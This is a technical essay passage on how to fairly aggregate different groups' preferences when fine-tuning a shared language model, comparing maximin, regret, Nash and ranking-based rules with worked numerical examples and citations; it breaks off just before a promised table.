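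A shared model can beat separate ones when groups have too little data or money to train good models themselves. In that case small groups have the worst fallbacks, so the egalitarian rule requires the shared model to do less for them.

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Kaneko and Nakamura avoid outside options. They set the zero point at a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone and maximise the product of gains from it. No group can have a bargaining advantage in that state. For a language model, the counterpart might be gibberish or an abusive answer. Zhong and colleagues' 2024 method is similar, because it maximises a Nash product measured from each party's own worst attainable reward.

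A very low zero point makes the Nash product behave more like a sum. Values of (2.5, 2.5) have a product of 6.25, which beats the product of 5 for (1, 5). If we lower both zeros by 10, the products become 156.25 and 165, and the second pair wins. Such an anchor causes a different problem for maximin. A group with strong measured preferences will give gibberish a very low score and so appear to gain a lot from any sensible answer, which leads maximin to prioritise the groups with weaker preferences.

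### A status quo that already favours one group

The main objection to anchoring on the starting model is that any advantage a group has under that model carries over into the result. Suppose fine-tuning can reach any pair of values that add up to 10 or less. If the starting model gives groups 1 and 2 values of 6 and 2, the egalitarian solution splits the remaining 2 points equally and gives (7, 3). If the starting values are 4 and 4, it gives (5, 5). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same results in both cases.

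This pattern is general. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined what happens when one party's fallback improves and nothing else changes. Under the best-known solutions, that party's payoff rises. With three or more groups, another group can also benefit. Bossert describes a better fallback as an increase in bargaining power.

A language model may start out favouring one group for reasons unrelated to fairness. That group may have written more of the text on the internet, or the people who wrote the demonstrations may share its tastes. Developers also choose the demonstrations, so they can shift the anchor without changing the preference data.

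Amartya Sen objected to Nash's bargaining solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). When unemployment is high, workers may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Even if a bargaining solution divides the gains from the contract evenly, we could still say the workers were exploited, because their fallback was so poor. Sen accepted that the theory might predict the wage, but denied that this made the wage fair.

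John Rawls made a similar point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) about an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. A pianist and a trumpeter live next door and must divide up the evenings for playing. The trumpeter would rather they both play at once than have silence, and the pianist would prefer silence. The trumpeter can therefore threaten to play every evening, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more of the evenings. Rawls replied that dividing benefits according to people's threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

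Saglam attributes the egalitarian solution to Rawls, and it shares his concern for the worst-off party. But Rawls compared the levels of primary goods that people end up with and did not subtract what they had before. With starting values of 6 and 2, a rule based only on levels would choose (5, 5), even though group 1 would lose a point.

David Gauthier and Ken Binmore both defended bargaining as a basis for fairness, but disagreed about where it should start. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that the parties must first give up whatever they gained by making others worse off. He imagined masters who free their slaves in return for a promise of voluntary service. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise, because they made it only to escape coercion. Gauthier therefore corrected the starting point before applying a bargaining rule closely related to the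 Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), Binmore started from the actual status quo. There is no authority outside society to enforce an agreement, so people have to go along with a reform, and those who would lose by it will resist. He then used an egalitarian bargain between parties who don't know which position in society they will occupy, and took the scale for comparing their gains from existing social norms.

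Gauthier's reply is easier to apply to language models. A developer who thinks the starting model is biased by its demonstrations could train a second model on demonstrations drawn equally from all groups, and use each group's value under that model as the anchor. If those values were 4 and 4, the outcome would be (5, 5). Group 1 would then do worse than under the actual starting model, so the developer gives up the guarantee against loss. Someone also has to decide which of a group's advantages are unfair.

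Binmore's argument carries less weight here because the developer can impose the result. It matters mainly where people can leave. If group 1's users would switch to a competitor rather than accept a worse model, the developer has a practical reason to keep them at 6, but that isn't a reason to call (7, 3) fair.

### The group with little left to gain

A good starting point can also make a group count as worst off. Suppose group 1 starts at 9 and can reach at most 9.2, while group 2 starts at 2 and can reach 7. The developer has to choose between two fine-tuned policies, P and Q.

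| | Group 1's value | Group 2's value | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 9.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Q | 9.1 | 7 | 0.1 | 5 |

Maximin on gains picks P, because its lowest gain is 0.2 and Q's is 0.1. Group 2 gives up 4 points so that group 1, which already has the higher value, can gain another 0.1. If the rewards are log-odds, members of group 1 would prefer an answer that is better by 0.1 about 52% of the time, which is barely more than chance, while members of group 2 would prefer one that is better by 4 about 98% of the time.

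The Nash product favors Q, at 0.5 compared with 0.2 for P. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also favors Q, since the groups get 50% and 100% of their largest possible gains, compared with 100% and 20% under P. Maximin on raw values favors Q too, if the levels of those values are meaningful.

The KL penalty makes the problem worse. Since every group gains at least β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref), that amount can't exceed the most that any one group could gain. If group 1 can gain at most 0.2 and β is 0.1, the new policy has to stay within a KL distance of 2 from the starting model, which is about the distance reached by sampling 19 answers to each prompt and keeping the best. The policy can't move further to benefit the other groups, even if the changes they want wouldn't lower group 1's reward.

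In the extreme case, the starting model is already the best available for one group, so that group's gain can't rise above zero. Any change then adds a penalty without raising the lowest gain, so the model stays as it is. The same happens if a group is indifferent between all answers.

When the lowest gains are tied, leximin goes on to raise the gains of the other groups, so an indifferent group no longer prevents them from benefiting.

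*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the same way, by normalising each party's utilities and then applying leximin.

If the developer subtracts the KL penalty from every group's gain, leximin still selects the starting model, because the indifferent group's score falls as soon as the model changes. A fixed limit on the KL distance avoids this. All the policies within the limit that harm no group then tie on the lowest gain, and leximin can choose among them based on the other groups' gains.

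Leximin doesn't help with P and Q, because 0.2 and 0.1 are not tied. It can also be very sensitive to small changes. Suppose group 1 can gain nothing and group 2 can gain 5, so leximin chooses gains of (0, 5). If a new policy with gains of (0.01, 0.01) becomes available, leximin switches to it. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) uses leximin on gains as an example of a discontinuous rule. Estimates of group values contain errors much larger than 0.01, so the choice could depend on noise.

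A developer could instead treat small differences as ties, for instance by letting the lowest gain fall up to 0.1 below its maximum and then raising the next-lowest gain as far as possible. With that tolerance, the rule would choose Q. To set the tolerance, the developer has to judge how much of one group's gain to give up for another's benefit, though the accuracy of the reward models gives some guidance.

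### Replacing the starting model between rounds

Developers often fine-tune in several rounds, starting each round from the model produced by the previous one. If they also update the anchors, each group's fallback includes whatever it gained in earlier rounds.

With the egalitarian solution, this need not affect the final result. Kalai's analysis includes a condition called step-by-step negotiation, under which the parties can settle a smaller problem first and use that agreement as the fallback for the larger one without changing the outcome. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (1977) shows that any rule that meets a condition on sequences of bargaining problems, along with three other conditions, must equalise gains on some scale. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterises weighted versions of the egalitarian solution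 using a related condition, that moving the fallback towards the solution must leave the solution unchanged.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fail the step-by-step test. Suppose both groups start at zero, and the first round can reach any values with V_1/4 + V_2 ≤ 1, perhaps because group 1's preferences are easier to learn. By the second round, any values with V_1 + V_2 ≤ 6 are reachable. We ignore the KL penalty within each round.

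| Rule | After round 1 | After round 2 | If done in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (0.8, 0.8) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Nash | (2, 0.5) | (3.75, 2.25) | (3, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2, 0.5) | (3.75, 2.25) | (3, 3) |

Under the last two rules, group 1's early lead becomes part of its fallback, so it ends up ahead only because training took place in two rounds.

Leximin can create the same problem. Suppose the first round could raise group 1 by up to 2 and group 2 by up to 0.5, without conflict. Plain maximin guarantees each group a gain of 0.5, and leximin also gives group 1 the remaining 1.5. If the second round starts from (2, 0.5), equal gains lead to (3.75, 2.25) again. Avoiding waste in an early round can therefore give one group a lasting advantage.

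Updating the anchors also guarantees that no group's measured reward falls from one round to the next. Fine-tuning continues until no policy would benefit every group. Once any group reaches its best attainable value, the others can't improve further under maximin with a KL penalty, however much they could still gain.

The developer can instead update the model in the KL penalty but keep the anchors at the original model's values. At the start of each round, the penalty is zero and the objective equals the lowest gain so far, so the lowest gain never falls. A group well ahead may now lose some of its lead if this helps the group that has gained least. In the leximin example, the second round would move the groups from (2, 0.5) to (3, 3), the same result as training in one round.

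If the developer retrains the reward models between rounds, the new models may have different constants, which would make the old anchor values no longer comparable with the new scores. To keep the original anchors, the developer should save a set of answers from the original model and score them again with each new reward model.

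## Anchoring to each group's best or worst attainable outcome

If a group already does well under the starting model, it has little left to gain, and a rule that equalises gains can then hold every other group back. A developer can avoid this by comparing each group's value with the best or worst that the group could get. Write V_g^max for the highest value that any available policy gives group g, and V_g^min for the lowest. There are three natural measures:

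- Regret, V_g^max − V_g(π), is how far the group falls short of its best outcome. If V_g^max is the anchor, the group's gain is minus its regret, so maximin picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- The gain over the worst outcome is V_g(π) − V_g^min. Zhong and colleagues used this measure in their 2024 version.
- The share of the range, (V_g(π) − V_g^min) / (V_g^max − V_g^min), runs from 0 to 1. It resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky measure, with the worst outcome in place of the fallback.

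Adding a constant to a group's rewards raises V_g(π), V_g^max and V_g^min equally, so the regret, the gain and the share of the range stay the same. Multiplying the rewards by a factor, which changes their unit, multiplies the regret and the gain by that factor but leaves the share of the range unchanged.

Suppose a model can give answer A or answer B, and we ignore the KL penalty. Group 1's reward is 3 higher for A than for B, so its members prefer A 95% of the time. Group 2's reward is 1 higher for B than for A, so its members prefer B 73% of the time. Maximin sets the chance of giving A so that the two groups score equally on the chosen measure.

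| Measure | Chance of A | Group 1's regret | Group 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gain over the worst outcome | 25% | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of the range | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Regret favours the group with the stronger measured preferences, because that group loses more reward when the outcome goes against its preferences. Anchoring to the worst outcome favours the group with the weaker preferences, as a gibberish fallback does.

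The share of the range treats the two groups alike, but it doesn't reflect how strongly each group prefers some answers to others. A group that prefers its favourite answer to its least favourite only 51% of the time has a range of 0.04, yet its scores still run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.02 in one of its rewards would shift its score by 0.5. If the group is indifferent, the share is undefined because its range is zero.

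### Regret as distance from a group's ideal model

In the theory of MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as a regret, the score of the model that would be best for that group alone minus the actual model's score, with the KL penalty included in both. They prove a lower bound on this gap for a model trained on one pooled reward, and the bound rises as the group's share of the population falls. To match this theory, the training loop would have to select the group with the largest gap, not the one with the lowest raw value, which depends on the constants that set each reward's zero point.

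With a KL penalty, this kind of regret has a simple form. Write J_g(π) for V_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and ν_g for the policy that maximises it, which is the ideal model for group g alone. A lemma in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states that, for a single reward, the regret equals β times the KL divergence from the best policy. We can apply it to each group's reward in turn. For one prompt, J_g(π) equals β ln Z_g − β · KL(π ‖ ν_g), where ln Z_g is the term that the SharedRep-RLHF proof dropped. The KL divergence is zero when π is the ideal policy, so J_g(ν_g) = β ln Z_g, and subtracting J_g(π) gives

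J_g(ν_g) − J_g(π) = β · KL(π ‖ ν_g)

With many prompts, we average both sides. Minimising the largest regret therefore means finding the policy that is closest to the ideal of the group furthest from it:

minimise over π: max_g KL(π ‖ ν_g)

The groups' constants no longer appear because they don't affect ν_g. With two groups, the smallest value of this maximum is the Chernoff information, which measures how easily one can tell from samples which of two distributions they came from.

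In the two-answer case, suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 1. Group 1's ideal model gives A 95% of the time and group 2's gives it 27%. The policy that minimises the largest regret gives A 68% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.37 from each ideal. As β falls towards zero, that policy's share of A approaches the 75% in the table. As β rises, the groups' weights approach equality, so under a very strong KL penalty the result is almost the same as fine-tuning on the average of the two rewards.

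Some developers train language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Suppose a developer trains one such model for each group, and each reaches its ideal ν_g. Since ν_g(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_g(x, y)/β) / Z_g(x), the developer can calculate a reward from the model's probabilities:

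β ln[ν_g(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r_g(x, y) − β ln Z_g(x)

This reward has no free constant, because the probabilities of ν_g must add up to 1. The amount subtracted, β ln Z_g(x), is the best score that group g could attain on the prompt. Maximin with these rewards therefore minimises the largest regret without further adjustment, provided it uses the same β and starting model.

This derivation assumes ideal conditions, and real training can depart from them. Suppose training moves half of the probability in one group's model from familiar answers to odd ones that no annotator has compared. If the familiar answers all lose probability in the same proportion, each loses 0.69β of reward, and the group looks worse off although its preferences haven't changed.

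### From worst-group loss to excess loss

Machine-learning researchers began using regret because of a different problem. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise its highest loss over several groups or possible test conditions. But some groups, such as certain topics in language modelling, are harder to predict than others whatever the model does. Oren and colleagues applied the approach to language modelling in 2019, and a later review found that such applications had mixed success.

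That review comes from *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022), which also gives a small example of the problem. Outcomes in group 1 are always 0.1, and outcomes in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must use a single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, for both groups, and its loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
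|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6, which lowers group 2's loss by 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21 compared with 0.3. Group 2 has the higher loss under both estimates because 0.25 of its loss is due to chance, which no estimate can remove. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

The levels of two losses are comparable because a loss of zero means a perfect prediction. Agarwal and Zhang still give a reason to subtract each group's minimum loss, and the case for subtracting is stronger for rewards, whose levels also contain an arbitrary constant.

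Regret can also be easier to estimate, because the noise cancels. For squared losses and a convex set of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the excess in worst-case regret shrinks as 1/n for n data points, while the corresponding error for worst-case loss can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n.

*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) gives the same reason for preferring regret to raw loss, but calls it "excess risk" because "regret" has another meaning in online learning.

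Economists also use worst-case regret to choose policies, although their worst case usually ranges over unknown facts, not over groups. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, interprets this regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for wrong decisions, but concedes that such a payment may be impossible to express in money. For a shared language model, the counterpart would be the compensation a group is owed for not getting its own model.

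### The group that no policy can help

Suppose group 1 asks questions in a language that the model barely knows, so its value stays between 0 and 0.1 under every policy, while group 2's value can be anywhere from 1 to 5. Even if these levels are meaningful, maximin on raw values always prioritizes group 1. It would raise group 1 from 0 to 0.1 even if this cut group 2 from 5 to 1. Group 1's regret is at most 0.1, so a rule based on regret prioritizes group 2 whenever group 2 is more than 0.1 below its best.

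*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) addresses this problem in training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each set of partners corresponds to a group. If training concentrates on the lowest score, it can get stuck on partners with whom every policy scores equally badly, and the agent learns nothing. Concentrating on the highest regret avoids this, because every policy has zero regret with those partners.

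In one experiment, agents played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with nine kinds of partner. An agent can score at most 3 against a partner who always defects, so this partner dominated training when the objective was to raise the lowest score. The resulting agent mostly defected, and did badly with partners who would have cooperated. The table shows the results with the training partners.

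| Trained on | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

A second experiment, in which two players run a kitchen, had different results. Training on the lowest score gave higher average scores throughout than training on regret. It also gave a lower maximum regret in a set of outside test scenarios, 118 compared with 187. Regret training gave a lower maximum regret only with the training partners, 231 compared with 266.

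One possible explanation is that the regrets were only estimates. Calculating a group's regret requires knowing the best possible result for that group. Villin and colleagues estimated this with a separate training run of 10 million steps for each scenario, while the main run had at most 40 million. The equivalent for a language model is to train a separate model for every group, which becomes expensive as the number of groups grows.

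Minimising the largest regret also solves the problem of the group with little left to gain. In the earlier example, group 1 could rise only from 9 to 9.2, and maximin on gains selected policy P, which left group 2 at 3 when it could have had 7. Group 2's regret under P is therefore 4. Under policy Q, group 1 has a regret of 0.1 and group 2 has none, so the largest regret is smaller under Q.

But an indifferent group can still hold others back if the regret includes the KL penalty, because that group's ideal model is then the starting model. Suppose group 1 is indifferent between A and B, group 2 still prefers B by 1, and β is 1. Group 2's ideal model chooses B 73% of the time, but the policy that minimises the largest regret chooses B only 62% of the time. As with gains, a fixed limit on the KL distance avoids this, because an indifferent group then has zero regret under every policy.

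Ignoring a group on the grounds that nobody can help it invites a moral objection. The speakers of the poorly supported language may be the worst served of all, and their low ceiling may result from the developer's own choice of training data. Regret takes the set of available policies as given, so it can't account for this objection. Villin and colleagues suggest using levels when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery. A developer could similarly require a minimum standard for every group and use regret above it, but would need an absolute measure of that standard.

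### Demanding and exaggerated ideals

Raising a group's anchor never lowers its weight, so a group gains influence if its best outcome is very good for it, even when no acceptable policy comes close to it. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and call the third arguably the right choice. Here the small number in their example is 0.01.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
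|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

The second model has the smallest maximum regret. Compared with the third, it lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 but raises group 2's by 0.5. If the first model were unavailable, group 1's best loss would be 0.5 and its regret under the third model only 0.01, so the rule would pick the third. The choice between the second and third models therefore depends on whether the first is available, even though the rule rejects the first either way. Any anchor based on the best available outcome violates independence in this way.

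One reply is to use a less extreme rule. In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026) raise each group's regret to a power α and minimise the average. With α = 1, this is the same as maximising average welfare, because each group's best value is fixed. As α rises, the largest regrets count for more, and in the limit only the largest matters.

This approach has been applied to a German mentoring programme that improved the job prospects of disadvantaged adolescents but harmed adolescents from better-off families. The hypothetical policymaker can't select participants by family background, much as a developer with a single model can't give each group its own.

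| α | Share mentored | Regret, disadvantaged | Regret, better-off | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Minimising only the largest regret would mean mentoring about 75%, which gives both groups a regret of about 0.17. Under the intermediate rules, a tiny improvement for one group can't justify an unlimited loss for another, but someone still has to choose α.

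Kitagawa and colleagues recommend using regret when policymakers mainly want each group to reach its potential and no group to suffer considerable harm. They note that groups with equal welfare can have very unequal regret. If two groups both have a welfare of 5, but one could reach at most 5 and the other 10, their regrets are 0 and 5. Whether the second group has a complaint depends on whether people are entitled to reach their potential or only to a decent result.

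Annotators could also exaggerate their preferences. In the two-answer case, suppose group 1's members start choosing A over B 99% of the time instead of 95%, which raises the gap in their rewards from 3 to 4.6. Minimising the largest regret then raises the chance of A from 75% to 82%. With the worst-outcome anchor, the exaggeration backfires by lowering the chance of A from 25% to 18%.

Stretching the whole scale leaves the share of the range at 50%, but group 1 can still manipulate it in another way. If its members honestly place a compromise answer at 0.75 of their range, they can choose as if it were almost as bad as their least favourite. The rule then treats the compromise as a poor result for group 1 and moves towards that group's favourite. Developers could make this harder by not telling annotators which group's model their choices will train, but people with a shared interest may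 not need that information.

### What counts as attainable

All three measures depend on which policies the developer includes. If any text is allowed, a single response can set a group's anchor. Suppose group 1's rewards for sensible answers run from 0 to 4, but its reward model gives one strange string of characters −20. Every sensible answer is then between 83% and 100% of the way from the group's worst reward to its best, so group 1 appears well served by any of them. A single strange response can also set the best outcome. A search for the highest or lowest reward is likely to find the reward model's errors, because the responses with extreme rewards tend to be very different from anything that annotators compared.

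A KL penalty reduces this problem by penalizing policies that favor responses the starting model rarely produces. Instead of V_g^min, a developer can use the lowest possible value of V_g(π) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose β is 1 and the starting model produces a strange response once in a million times. If that response's reward is 10 below that of all the others, it lowers this anchor by only 0.02. But if its reward is 20 below, it lowers the anchor by about 6, so very large reward errors can still distort the anchor. Percentiles of sampled responses are safer, since one rare response hardly affects them.

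The KL limit also affects how the groups compare. If a group's rewards for the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy within a KL distance of τ raises the group's value by s√(2τ). This increase is the gap between the starting model's value and the best-outcome anchor, and the table shows it for two groups.

| KL limit τ | Group 1 (s = 1) | Group 2 (s = 3) | Difference |
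|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

When the limit τ is 0, the only available policy is the starting model, so this anchor is the same as the starting model's. A larger limit raises the anchor more for the group with stronger measured preferences. A developer who relaxes the limit to get a better model may therefore unintentionally shift influence between groups.

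The share of the range avoids this when rewards are normally distributed, because the best and worst outcomes are equally far from the starting value. Each group's share is then ½ plus its gain over the starting model divided by 2s√(2τ). Changing τ rescales both groups' gains by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which group is behind. Real reward distributions are often lopsided, so this holds only approximately. With the other two measures, the developer can at least fix τ before training, use the same limit for the anchors and the final policy, and check whether a somewhat different limit would change which group is worst off.

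### Ratios to a group's own best

Brodkey and colleagues compare each group with its own best outcome by dividing instead of subtracting. A group's distortion is the best average utility it could get from any fixed set of response probabilities within a KL limit, divided by the average utility it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its own best set of fixed probabilities.

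Distortion is the ratio of a group's best attainable utility to its actual utility, so it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, but it changes if a constant is added to the group's utilities. Suppose group 1 has a utility of 0.6 and could have 0.9, while group 2 has 0.1 and could have 0.2. Group 2 is worse off by distortion, at 2 compared with 1.5. If we add 0.5 to all of group 2's utilities, its distortion falls to 1.17 and group 1 becomes worse off. Regret, the difference between attainable and actual utility, stays at 0.3 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2. Brodkey and colleagues need their 0-to-1 scale because distortion depends on where each group's zero point is set.

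Their coffee study used ratings from 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and expertise. In a second study, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 personas while rating six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, using group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
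| The same method without group membership | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning looks for a single policy that no alternative would beat in comparisons across the whole population. In the coffee study, both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several groups, so the worst-served group did better with no training. This didn't happen in the second study, partly because the untrained policy gave a third of its probability to two factually wrong answers.

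The first method can serve different responses to different groups, so its lead shows how much groups lose by sharing one policy, not which shared policy would be fairest. When the model's responses can depend on the individual user, a group's distortion can fall below 1. For example, if half of a group wants A and half wants B, any fixed policy satisfies half of them on average, while a model that gives each user the response they want satisfies everyone.

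The same example shows a weakness of anchoring to a group's own best outcome. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, every policy gives the group an average of 0.5, which is also its best attainable value. Its regret is therefore zero and its distortion is 1, even under a policy that always gives A and never satisfies half the members. Brodkey and colleagues measure how far a group's best outcome falls short of what its members could each get individually, and separate the part due to disagreement within the group from the part due to the KL limit. A developer who relies on regret could use the disagreement part to find groups that need splitting before treating low regret as a sign that the model serves them well.

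## Replacing reward levels with losses, ranks or absolute judgements

An anchor corrects reward levels that the comparison data do not determine. A developer can instead drop those levels and compare groups on another measure, such as how well the policy predicts each group's choices, how it ranks among all possible policies, or how many people call its answers good. These measures also have zero points, and a worst-off rule depends on those zero points as it does on an anchor.

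### Worst-group loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use DPO to train one language model on several groups' comparisons. (Their method shares its initials with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm usually called GRPO.) For a comparison in which a member of group g chose y_w over y_l, let

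h = ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The quantity h measures how far fine-tuning has shifted the odds towards the chosen answer. The policy's predicted probability of the choice is σ(βh), and a group's DPO loss is the average of −ln σ(βh) over its comparisons. The method looks for the policy that minimises the highest group loss.

The algorithm gives each group a weight α_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

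1. Draw one comparison from the pooled data and calculate its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by exp(η · ℓ · N/N_g), then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a step size, N_g is the number of comparisons from the group, and N is the total.
3. Update the policy on the comparison, in proportion to α_g · N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g makes up for drawing small groups less often. Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights, η is 0.5, and the algorithm draws one comparison from each, with losses of 0.9 and 0.5. The weights become 60% and 40%.

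The loss depends only on the policy's probabilities and people's choices, so adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change it. But under the starting model h is zero for every comparison, so every group's loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693. The rule therefore treats all groups as equally well off under the starting model, whatever they think of its answers.

To reach a loss of zero, the policy would have to predict every choice with certainty, which is impossible if people are inconsistent or disagree within their group. If a share q of a group picks one answer over another, the lowest average loss is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which the policy reaches when it assigns that choice probability q.

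| Share picking the more popular answer | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 55% | 0.688 |
| 73% | 0.582 |
| 95% | 0.191 |

A group whose choices are close to coin flips therefore has a loss near 0.693 even under its ideal policy, so "worst off" partly means "hardest to predict". Suppose group 1's members agree 95% of the time, group 2's agree 55% of the time, and the two groups ask about different things. Once the policy predicts group 2 as well as possible, any loss below 0.688 for group 1 is equally good by this rule, although group 1's loss could fall to 0.191. The algorithm also keeps moving weight to group 2, which slows learning for group 1.

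The same problem arises when groups want different answers to the same prompt. In the earlier two-answer case, group 1 prefers A 95% of the time, group 2 prefers B 73% of the time, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Both groups start with a loss of 0.693. Moving towards A raises group 2's loss and moving towards B raises group 1's, so the rule leaves the model unchanged, however strong either group's preference is. If we first subtract each group's lowest possible loss from its actual loss, the chance of A rises to 64% when β is 1.

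In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) make this subtraction for medical predictions, where some patients have had less informative tests than others. They estimate each group's lowest loss by training models on part of its data and testing them on the rest. They then lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with fewer patients. This raises the estimated excess loss most for small groups, so any error tends to give them more weight. Their full method, which also shares information between groups, reduced the highest group loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods.

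### What the experiments show, and when groups stop competing

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on 300 simulated comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed in both size and preferences, it gave a lower worst-group loss and a lower worst "reward error" than ordinary training. The reward error is a regret, the true reward of a group's best answer minus the true reward of the answer the trained model ranks highest.

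The two measures didn't always agree. In one variant, the groups were the same size but weighted the same features differently. The researchers also used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO but a higher worst reward error, meaning that it improved predictions for the worst-predicted group but left some group with worse answers. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

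The second test used survey questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology, with 572 from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. For each question, the country's most popular answer counted as the winner and another answer, chosen at random, as the loser. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with five random seeds. Compared with plain IPO, the robust version lowered the highest group loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The paper shows these gains in charts without stating their size.

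The algorithm moved weight to the second and fifth groups, which the model had predicted worst before this training. If the numbering follows the list above, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why the model predicted it poorly, and Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model struggles with these two groups. Disagreement within a country can't directly explain the poor predictions either, because a 51% majority and a 95% majority produce the same training label.

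Each prompt also named the country whose opinion it asked about, so the model could give each country a different answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when a model knows which group it is serving, the ordinary solution also solves the worst-off problem, because each group gets its own ideal policy. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can still change which group scores lowest, but no group's score can be improved further.

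In practice the groups still share the model's parameters, and training may fit some better than others. The survey experiment therefore shows that robust training can even out how well a model learns about different groups, but not how to settle a conflict between groups that must share one answer, which is the problem MaxMin-RLHF addresses.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, compare policies using only the order in which each party ranks them, because watching what people do can't reveal the zero or the unit of their rewards.

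With infinitely many policies, ranking them means measuring how much of the space of policies each one beats. For a language model with one prompt and three possible answers, each policy is a list of three probabilities. We can draw all such lists as a triangle, with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at the corners. A policy's score for group g is the share of the triangle that the group likes no better:

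F_g(π) = volume of {π′ : V_g(π′) ≤ V_g(π)} / volume of all policies

For longer conversations, Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies again form a shape whose volume can be measured.

In the earlier example, group 1's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0, and group 2's are 0, 1 and 1.5. Always giving B beats 75% of the points in the triangle for group 1 and 67% for group 2. Always giving A or C scores 100% for one group and 0% for the other, so if the model must always give the same answer, maximin on these scores selects B. Adding 4 to one group's rewards changed the earlier choice to A or C, but it doesn't change this one.

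Alamdari and colleagues use the scores in several voting rules. One, a version of the Borda count, adds them up. Another, the proportional veto core, lets a coalition block a policy if all its members prefer a large enough part of the space to that policy. The larger the coalition, the smaller that part needs to be. With n parties, this guarantees that each party prefers the chosen policy to roughly 1/n of the space, which is half for two parties but only a tenth for ten.

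Like the share of the range, the scores run from 0 for a group's worst policy to 1 for its best, regardless of how much the group cares which policy is chosen. Applying maximin to them therefore assumes that two groups are equally well off when they are equally far up their own rankings.

The scores also assume that equal volumes of the space should count equally, and volume depends on how we list the answers. Suppose group 1 wants A and group 2 wants B. With only these two answers, maximin gives A half the time. Now suppose B can be worded in k ways, and each group likes all k equally. A policy that gives A with probability t then scores 1 − (1 − t)^k for group 1 and (1 − t)^k for group 2. Setting these equal gives the following results.

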